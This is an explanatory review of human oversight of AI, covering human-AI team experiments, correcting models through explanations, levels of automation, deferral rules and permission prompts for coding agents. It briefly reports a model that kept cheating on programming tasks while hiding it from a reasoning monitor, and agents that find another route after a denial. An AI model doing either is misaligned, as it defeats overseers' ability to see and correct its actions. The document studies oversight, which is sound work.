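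Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because the reader can check a path without knowing how the AI found it. An unbroken path to an exit proves that the exit is right, and a path through a wall shows that something is wrong. Most methods that produce highlights, charts and feature scores describe the model's behaviour without showing whether its answer is right. A loan officer may learn exactly how much an applicant's debt affected a score and still have no quick way to check whether the applicant will repay. The maze studies therefore support giving people answers they can verify more strongly than they support explaining models.

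### The results of many experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. In the earlier example, if individual scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, the pair's 83% gives a g of about 0.3 against the person's 80% and about −0.2 against the AI's 85%.

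The real averages followed the same pattern. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger, at −0.27, in tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed an average gain of 0.19. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, and their gain was not significantly different from zero, but the two kinds of task did differ significantly from each other.

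Vaccaro's team suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally than decisions, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. An overseer's job is closer to this, so the gains in creation tasks are weak evidence about whether people can catch a model's errors.

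Relative skill mattered more than the kind of task. The combination of people and AI beat both by an average effect size of 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, people will find it harder to catch an AI's errors in areas where it becomes better than they are.

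Including an explanation made no significant difference to the results. The suggestion that researchers should give the question less attention goes rather far, because the comparison pooled all kinds of explanation and the sample was too small to detect whether some kinds help only in certain tasks. The comparison could easily have missed a benefit limited to explanations that make answers easy to check.

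### Explanations from language models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

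This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The finding is exploratory, since experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Gains over people alone can also arise when people simply agree more often with a strong AI, and they were larger when the AI alone outperformed people alone. The analysis therefore does not establish that explanations from language models help people catch mistakes. Its data may also contain errors, as the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent disagreed with 10% of the screening decisions and 17% of the later decisions about which papers to include.

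Explanations might help more slowly, by teaching people to do the task so they can recognise a bad answer themselves. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could teach people a strategy for finding faults. The best strategy is to choose a test that rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, as in a binary search. A program first learned this strategy as a set of logical rules. Language models then translated the rules into plain English, and human experts chose the final explanations from those that AI judges had rated highest.

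The analysis covered 144 people who practised on electrical circuits. 40 learned only from practice with feedback, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone then chose the first test to run in 15 new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and ordered lists. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem.

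An exploratory analysis found one advantage for the experts' explanations: among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those who read them did better on circuits than either of the other groups. The language models' explanations gave these people no advantage over practice alone, although AI judges had rated such explanations above the templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies. Ai and colleagues blame the length and complexity of the models' explanations, which did not lower their scores under the judges' criteria. The models included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer ones might explain the strategy better, but a high score from an AI judge would not be enough to show it.

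### Fifteen minutes with an AI

Most of this evidence comes from single sessions with people recruited online. The review tasks took 13 minutes on average, the meal experiment took 15, and the maze studies paid people for about 20 minutes. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that even their pooled results do not show how working with AI affects learning over a longer period.

Some of the researchers also deliberately limited what people could learn during the session. Vasconcelos's team gave no feedback in the main part of the maze studies, to keep participants' opinion of the AI from changing. In their first three experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team put the oddest apartments last because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. These are sensible ways to isolate the effect of an explanation, but they remove the experience that would teach a regular user where the model fails.

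Bansal's participants did find out after each answer whether they were right, and the researchers suspect this is why the results for book reviews were different. The AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy to spot, and people may have learned to rely on it less within 50 reviews. Nobody retested them a week later, so we don't know whether they would have remembered which reviews the AI got wrong or just trusted it less on all of them.

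## Can people correct a model through its explanations?

A person who spots a bad reason in an explanation can usually only reject that one prediction. Some researchers have therefore built systems that let people correct a model's reasons, as well as its answers, through its explanations.

### What a label leaves out

A model can be right for the wrong reason. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would have to return to hospital. It learned that asthma lowered the risk, although pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma. The labels were correct, but the asthma patients in the data had done well because they received better care. More labels from the same hospital would have taught the model the same thing.

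People can't use ordinary label feedback to show that a model gave the right label for the wrong reason. If a classifier recognises a wolf by the snow around it, a person who confirms the label "wolf" also strengthens the link with snow. By correcting the explanation, the person can indicate that the animal is a wolf but the snow is irrelevant.

### Explanatory debugging

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, a program that lets users edit the reasons it displays for its predictions. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders by topic. For each message, it shows the words that affected the prediction, with the most influential in the largest type. A separate panel lists every word the classifier uses, with bars showing how strongly the word counts towards each topic.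 Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar to change a word's influence.

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which is simple enough to display almost completely. It estimates how likely a word is to appear in messages on a topic:

P(word given topic) = (p + F) / (total of p and F for all words)

F is the number of times the word occurs in that topic's training messages. The number p is normally 1, so that a word the classifier hasn't yet seen in a topic doesn't get a probability of zero. Dragging a bar upwards increases p, as if the word had occurred more often.

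Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur a total of 90 times in each folder, and "goalie" occurs once in each. The probability of "goalie" is 2/100 for both hockey and baseball, so the word has no effect on the prediction. If the user raises p for "goalie" in hockey to 10, its probability in hockey becomes 11/109, or about 10%. Each "goalie" in a new message now multiplies the odds of hockey by about five.

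As users label more messages, F grows and p would matter less, so EluciDebug rescales p to preserve the correction. Kulesza and colleagues made it a principle to always honour feedback, citing a study of learning thermostats in which people gave up on devices that seemed to ignore them. They also wanted corrections to be easy to undo, because a correction can make the classifier worse.

They tested the program with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Everyone had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that sorted messages about hockey and baseball, starting with 10 labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full program, while the other 37 could only label messages and saw no explanations. The table gives accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of messages assigned to a topic that belong there with the share of that topic's messages that the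 classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Average result | Labels only | Explanations and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 of the classifier they built | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 when retrained on their labels using every word | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People with the full program also made about 61 changes to words, and each of their actions improved the classifier about twice as much as an action by the label-only group. However, the label-only classifier was limited to ten words that the program selected, while people with the full program could add as many as they liked. When Kulesza and colleagues removed this limit afterwards, the label-only group's classifiers did better. That comparison left out the word corrections, so it mainly shows that 182 labels are better than 47. It doesn't show what people could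 achieve with both many labels and word corrections.

The result for understanding also calls for caution. People had to say why a classifier would put short messages in one folder or the other. The group with explanations scored 6.8 out of 8 at spotting influential words with no obvious link to the topic, against 2.8 for the other group. But only the group with explanations had a list of important words to look at during the test. Neither group understood well that the number of messages in each folder also affected predictions, although the full program displayed this every time.

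### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Dragging a bar works because the classifier has a separate number for each word. A neural network has no single number for snow. Ross and colleagues therefore let a person mark the irrelevant parts of an example, and then train the network to be less sensitive to them. Training tries to reduce the following loss:

loss = prediction error + sensitivity to marked features + size of the weights

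In symbols, this is

L = Σₙ [ −ln(pₙ) + λ₁ × Σ_d (A_nd × g_nd)² ] + λ₂ × Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here pₙ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label for example n. A_nd is 1 if the person marked feature d as irrelevant in that example, and 0 if not. The gradient g_nd measures how quickly the sum of the logarithms of the network's probabilities for all categories changes when that feature changes slightly. The θᵢ are the network's weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

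Suppose a person marks one snow feature in a picture of a wolf, and λ₁ is 1. One network gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 and has a gradient of 0.5 for the snow, so its loss, ignoring the weights, is 0.11 + 0.25 = 0.36. Another network gives "wolf" only 0.80 but has a gradient of 0.1 for the snow, so its loss is 0.22 + 0.01 = 0.23. Training favours the second network, although it gives the right answer a lower probability.

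Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but only 55% in the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level that the same kind of network reached on pictures without squares.

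Someone still has to choose λ₁, and the usual method of comparing scores for several values on held-out data can fail. If the held-out pictures contain the same telltale squares, the network that relies on them most will score best. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the prediction error and the sensitivity penalty are roughly equal in size.

They also suggest a method for cases where nobody knows in advance which features are misleading. The program trains a series of networks and penalises each one for using the features that earlier ones relied on most. An expert can then choose the network whose explanation makes the most sense.

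### One cycle of CAIPI

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, combined explanation corrections with active learning. Their method, CAIPI, is named after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because it uses LIME to explain predictions. With photographs of animals, a cycle could go like this:

1. The program trains a classifier on the labelled photographs and picks an unlabelled one that is likely to be informative.
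2. It shows a person the photograph, the prediction "wolf" and LIME's explanation, which highlights three patches of snow.
3. The person agrees that the animal is a wolf but marks the three patches as irrelevant. (If the prediction were wrong, CAIPI would ask only for the right label.)
4. The program makes copies of the photograph, replaces a marked patch in each with random or substitute content, and labels every copy "wolf". Five copies for each patch give 15 new examples.
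5. It adds the photograph and the copies to the training data, and trains the classifier again.

The new examples keep the same label whatever the patch contains, so the snow becomes less useful for predicting the label. This method works with any classifier that can be retrained, whereas the penalty needs a model with gradients. But the extra examples take up space and slow down training.

Teso and Kersting tested the correction step on pictures of clothing with misleading patches in the corners. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each training picture, and 85% with three or five. The altered copies raised accuracy, but the experiment didn't test whether a person could supply the corrections. The researchers added copies for every training picture and used a program with access to the patch locations to mark the patches.

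Corrections also can't teach a classifier something it is badly suited to learn. In another test, two rules about coloured squares fitted all the labels, and the simulated user wanted the classifier to use a particular one. One type of classifier moved clearly towards that rule, but another, which tended to spread its weight over many features, hardly responded.

### Diseased leaves on a telltale gel

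Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied these ideas to detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet. They used 2,410 images of small discs cut from leaves and placed on agar, a nutrient gel. A hyperspectral camera recorded many wavelengths of light, including some that people can't see.

A neural network classified the leaves with 99% accuracy, which was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Maps of the regions that influenced the network showed that, for infected leaves, it relied on the gel under them. This gel reflected light differently from the gel under healthy leaves, so the network could classify the samples without using the leaves themselves.

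A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason. The researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty. The new maps highlighted the leaves, and often the disease spots that the network had previously ignored. That alone is weak evidence, because the penalty acts directly on the maps. A better test was to replace the gel in the test images:

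| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original gel | 99% | 95% |
| Gel replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Gel replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

These percentages average the accuracy for healthy and infected leaves, so 50% is no better than guessing. The correction lowered accuracy on the original images by four points but made the network much less dependent on the gel. Accuracy still fell when the gel changed, so some dependence may remain, though the drop could also be because the altered images were unlike any in the training data.

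The same correction failed with ordinary colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalties ranging from 0.1 to 1,000, and the network never completely stopped using the background. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that a colour camera doesn't record, so the colour images may have lacked a good enough alternative to the gel.

### What the corrections depend on

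Every method here assumes that the explanation is faithful to the model. If LIME highlights snow that the classifier barely used, the user will correct a fault that doesn't exist and may miss the real one.

A faithful explanation can still be too vague for a user to correct. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, give the example of an explanation that highlights a red sports car. The model may have responded to the colour, the type of car or the presence of any car at all, and a user who marks the region as irrelevant rejects all three. They describe FIND, a tool for text classifiers that partly avoids this problem. It shows which words across the training set activate each of the model's internal features, and lets the user switch a feature off.

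The user may also be wrong, or may have no way to express what they know. A doctor who saw that the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective could mark asthma as irrelevant. This would remove the dangerous pattern, but asthma is relevant, and the doctor wants to reverse its effect in the model. Ross and colleagues left that kind of correction to future work. The biologist had an easier decision, since anyone can see that the gel is not part of the leaf, even without knowing what early infection looks like.

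Her decision also took unusually little work, because one rule covered every image. In a small experiment with coloured squares, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch to a different rule. They reduced this to 50 by including marked examples in every step of training. Tasks where the irrelevant part differs from case to case could need far more work, and real users can also get tired or careless, unlike simulated ones.

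Faithfulness is a more serious problem with language models, because training a model on objections to its written reasoning can make that reasoning less faithful. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a second model found signs of cheating in its reasoning about programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model often still cheated but no longer revealed it in its reasoning. Objections from people to the same sentences could have the same effect.

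### Correcting a system can lower trust in it

Giving feedback also affects the person who gives it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had people work with a simulated system that detected objects in images. Those who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response.

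The same researchers found that the effect depends on the task. In the first experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), some people adjusted the boxes that the system drew around objects, while others only indicated whether its classification was right. Those who adjusted boxes gave lower ratings for accuracy and trust. Whether people believed that the system was learning from them made no significant difference. All groups thought the system became less accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed.

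In two further experiments, people edited the list of words most relevant to a passage's topic. This is closer to correcting an explanation, and it did not lower trust or perceived accuracy. People in all groups even thought the system was improving, although it was not. Honeycutt and colleagues had predicted less harm here because the choice of relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so editing them can feel like adapting the system to one's own view, whereas adjusting a box means fixing a plain mistake. That is plausible, but images and text differ in other ways too. An overseer needs to know whether the system is changing, and people misjudged this in both settings.

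Wrong explanations can also reduce trust even when every answer is right. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated classifier whose accuracy rose to 100%. Those shown explanations that settled on a wrong rule trusted the classifier less than those who saw the same predictions without explanations. This reaction was sensible, but the participants could not correct the rule.

### How close is this to mutual adaptation?

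Correcting a model's explanations comes closer to mutual adaptation than labeling does, because the person sees why the model made a prediction and their objection is used to train the model. But designers usually plan for only the model to change. CAIPI's cycle, for example, ends when the model is good enough or the budget for questions runs out, regardless of what the user has understood.

EluciDebug is a partial exception, since Kulesza and colleagues measured both the classifier and its users' understanding. People who understood the classifier better also tended to build better ones, although the correlation was weak (0.28). The study lasted only half an hour, and the program did not adjust its explanations to what each person had misunderstood. In *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on active interaction with AI and found that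 only a handful of studies let users modify how a system works, as EluciDebug does. Most recent work of this kind was in low-risk areas such as education and leisure.

A one-sided design can miss what people could learn from a model. In the sugar beet study, the corrected network could still identify some infected leaves that had no visible spots, mainly by using light that people can't see. It may have picked up an early sign of disease that the biologist could have learned from, but the study measured only what the network had learned from her.

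## How is control divided while a system runs?

The biologist finished correcting the sugar beet network before anyone relied on its answers. Someone also has to decide which actions a system takes alone while in use, which it refers to a person, and how a person can interrupt it. Designers usually make these choices in advance, and an overseer's authority depends on them.

### Ten levels of automation

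Engineers faced this problem early with machines that operators couldn't reach. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people on the surface could control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms with help from a computer. They set out ten levels of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later restated for automation in general:

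| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
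| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it judges this necessary |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

For an overseer, the biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the operator is distracted, nothing happens at level 5, but the computer goes ahead at level 6.

A single level rarely describes a whole system, so Parasuraman and colleagues rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software that reads mammograms may do all the analysis but leave the decision to a radiologist. The scale also describes only formal authority, so the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms were still working at level 4.

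Taking over from a computer can be awkward even when the operator has a clear right to do it. The operator of an experimental computer-controlled arm at MIT in the 1970s could interrupt the computer by pulling on the control stick. But by then the stick and the arm could be in different positions, and the system had to deal with the mismatch before the operator could steer.

High levels of automation also leave operators with great responsibility and very little to do. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing number of such jobs. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains that researchers proposed intermediate levels partly to keep operators involved. But a fixed intermediate level gives the operator the same share of the work in a quiet hour as in an emergency.

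### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation moves tasks between the operator and the machine during use. The trigger may be the operator's workload, the operator's performance, or an event such as an engine fire. Some systems estimate workload from heart rate or brain activity.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested whether this could help people notice automation failures in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants spent three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system handled the engine gauges and sometimes failed. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. For the remaining participants, the gauges stayed automated throughout.

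All groups detected few of the failures in the first 40 minutes. After the 10 minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more. Both the timetable and the performance rule helped, so the benefit may have come mostly from doing the task again rather than from fitting the timing to each person. The study is also too short to show how often someone would need to return to manual work over months on the job.

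Adaptive automation changes the division of work from minute to minute, but the rule for changing it normally stays as the designer wrote it. Frequent changes to the division can leave the operator unsure who is doing what.

### Acting, asking or waiting

Instead of moving whole tasks, a program can decide case by case whether to involve a person. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out a rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could fill in the calendar, ask first or do nothing. Horvitz's rule was to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

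expected utility = p × value if the user wants the action + (1 − p) × value if not

Suppose the values are as follows:

| | User wants a meeting | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 100 | −100 |
| Ask | 80 | −10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

If p is 0.5, asking is worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 10 = 35 points, while acting and waiting are each worth 0. With these values, the program should wait when p is below about 11%, ask when it is between 11% and 82%, and act above that. If an unwanted action lost 1,000 points instead of 100, the program should act only when p is above 98%.

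The penalty for interrupting the user also matters. If the user is busy and the penalty for each question rises by 40 points, asking is never the best option, so the program should wait below 50% and act above it. A busy user would get fewer questions and more unapproved actions. That is tolerable for a calendar entry that takes a moment to delete, but in other settings an unapproved action may do the most harm when the user is busiest. The rule can account for this only if someone has set a high enough penalty for the mistake.

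Horvitz also wanted such programs to keep learning about their users' goals. Many later systems adopted the idea of a threshold without this continued learning.

### Learning to defer

LookOut's question was easy for the user, who knew whether they wanted a meeting. A program that classifies X-rays or loan applications has to ask for a judgement that the person may get wrong. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel presented in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), takes both partners' errors into account. Developers use past cases to estimate where the model does well and where the reviewer does, and train the system to hand over cases accordingly. In a simple version, the system defers if

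reviewer's accuracy − cost of asking > model's accuracy

where both accuracies are for cases like the one at hand. Suppose a correct decision is worth 100 points, the model is 70% sure of its answer (and right 70% of the time when it is this sure), the reviewer is right on 80% of such cases, and asking costs 5 points. Keeping the case is worth 70 points on average and handing it over is worth 80 − 5 = 75, so the system hands it over.

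Now suppose the reviewer's accuracy on these cases falls to 72%, perhaps because the clinic has doubled the number of cases per hour or because the reviewer has lost skill through lack of practice. Handing the case over is now worth only 72 − 5 = 67 points, so the system should keep it. But a rule fitted to the old data still uses the old 80% figure and hands the case over, losing 3 points per case. This mistake is hard to see from the results because the reviewer is still right slightly more often than the model, and the referral is worse only after the 5 points deducted for asking.

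To update the rule, the developers need enough checked decisions to detect a change in the reviewer's accuracy. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time, chance typically moves the accuracy measured in a sample of 100 decisions by about 4 percentage points, so 100 checked cases would barely be enough to detect a fall to 72%. The developers also need to know the correct answers, which can take years to arrive for loans. If the system then stops handing over such cases, it also stops collecting evidence on whether the reviewer's accuracy has recovered.

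### A robot that asks for help

A deferral rule also fails if the model's stated confidence is wrong, and language models are often confident in false answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tackled this for robots that use a language model to plan. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, one of them metal, the robot should ask which bowl they mean. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for turning unreliable scores into sets of answers with a known error rate:

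1. The language model proposes four possible next steps. The program adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five.
2. The researchers do the same for 400 example situations and record the score that the model gives to the correct option in each.
3. They find the threshold that the correct option's score reaches in the desired share of examples, such as 85%, with a small correction for the limited sample.
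4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise, it asks a person.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain as options and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl scores 0.9, the robot goes ahead.

The robot still achieves its target rate when the scores are poor, but it asks for help more often. In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, the planner chose a correct step in 87% of trials with help, compared with 62% without. It asked for help in 67% of trials, while a simpler method needed help in 81% to do as well. When Ren and colleagues tried the kitchen problems with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the planner also chose correctly 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of cases. In a longer task, sorting toy food, the robot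 with the original model asked at least once in 92% of trials.

The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The kitchen robot sometimes chose well but failed to carry out the step, so it completed 76% of its tasks. The guarantee also assumes that people always answer correctly. If they chose the wrong option one time in ten, up to 7 more in every 100 kitchen trials would fail.

The last assumption is that new situations resemble the 400 examples. This may stop being true if a household buys unfamiliar appliances or changes its habits, and the method does not update the threshold on its own. Somebody has to notice that recalibration is needed, though it would be fairly quick, since labelling the examples took between 1.5 and 4 hours.

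### Cues that warn of misplaced trust

People may also fail to notice when a machine has become unreliable. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested a program designed to detect this and warn them. Participants flew a simulated drone over a road and, at each checkpoint, either let the drone look for potholes automatically or inspected a photograph themselves. The researchers told participants that people got about 75% of manual inspections right. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after six checkpoints a storm began and its accuracy fell to 50%. An on-screen display showed the drop.

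The program inferred that someone trusted the drone too much if they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. It then gave one of four cues, while a control group got none. The results for the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints were:

| Cue | Manual inspections before storm | Manual inspections during storm | Accuracy during storm |
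|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The storm figures cover the six checkpoints at which participants could have received a cue. Without a cue, most people carried on as before, although they could hear the thunder and see the drone's reliability on the screen. The written warning, "This choice might not be a good idea", was the only cue that led to significantly more manual inspections than no cue. It also made people better at telling potholes from clear road, on a measure that separates this ability from a general tendency to report potholes. Differences in plain accuracy were not statistically significant. Another 78 people were excluded from the analysis because they had steered the drone off course, so the groups were small and unequal.

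Unlike most explanation methods, this program responds to each person's behaviour. However, Okamura and Yamada could time the warnings well because they controlled the weather and knew how reliable the drone was. A real system would have to estimate its own accuracy and the person's, the same two numbers that become outdated in a deferral rule. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a later method, Pred-RC, that also predicts how a cue would affect someone's reliance before deciding whether to show it.

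### Permission prompts and automatic approval

AI agents have usually divided control with their users through permission prompts, a level-5 arrangement in which the agent stops and asks before it runs a command or changes a file. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that this autonomy need not rise automatically with the agent's abilities. In practice, users make much of this choice.

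Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how this came about with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Frequent approval prompts led to "approval fatigue", where people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Users who wanted fewer prompts could confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area where it could do little damage, which took work to set up. They could also turn the prompts off, which Anthropic considered unsafe in most situations.

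Experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (the stretches of work between its starting and stopping), and experienced users in around 9%.

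Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor actively and have changed only their method. This is less reassuring given that most of the reasons for interrupting concern getting the work done, though a correction may well prevent damage. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Other users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The figures also come from the company's own product, and its own model classified the reasons. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

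The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains its models to do this, but acknowledges that the data do not show whether the agent stops at the right moments. Its questions have no statistical guarantee like the kitchen robot's.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's working environment. Manual approval returns if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and the agent can't make progress, so this is adaptive automation triggered by an event.

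Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

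The comparison probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work, because the testers were in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when it runs longer without interruption. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% resembles the flight simulator result, in which people missed most failures of a system that usually worked.

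Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't show that they review carelessly, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, though, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, which could explain some of the difference.

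Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may care more about the plan. They may also find a plan in ordinary language easier to judge than a line of code, which would fit the evidence that people check an answer more when checking takes little effort.

### Approving without looking

Independent researchers have found the same habit among people who are careful in other parts of their work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than others, so knowing the risk does not seem to be enough to prevent the habit. The data are self-reported, and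 the sample does not represent developers in general.

Reviewing an agent's code does not replace reviewing its actions, because an agent can read a password file or delete data and leave no trace in the code it hands over. Wu and colleagues also found that the freedom people gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. This suggests that autonomy did not depend mainly on risk. If it did, a developer would probably allow an agent more freedom when writing a test than when releasing software.

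Some approval prompts are almost impossible to review properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompts gave too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

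People can miss faults even while they are checking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect or code that visibly failed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and still felt highly confident. Some made only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. Their clicks and edits would have looked like oversight in a usage log, which is another reason to be cautious about treating interruptions as evidence of good monitoring.

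Frequent approval is also an unreliable sign of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a system that learned from approvals could wrongly infer trust. The same study notes that agents often look for another route when someone denies a request. This is useful if the user objected only to the route, but if they objected to the aim, the agent may do what they had tried to prevent.

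People can instead set rules about consequences they understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes plain-language rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Users without a software background can set these rules to allow, block or ask. A user can then block deletion with one rule instead of recognising it in hundreds of commands. But a rule written in advance may fit a later situation badly.

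### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Providers must build these measures into the system where feasible, or specify steps for the organisation that uses it. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

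The Act allows different levels of automation for different systems. A system that acts first and informs people afterwards could comply if those people can understand it and intervene in time. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although legislators can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

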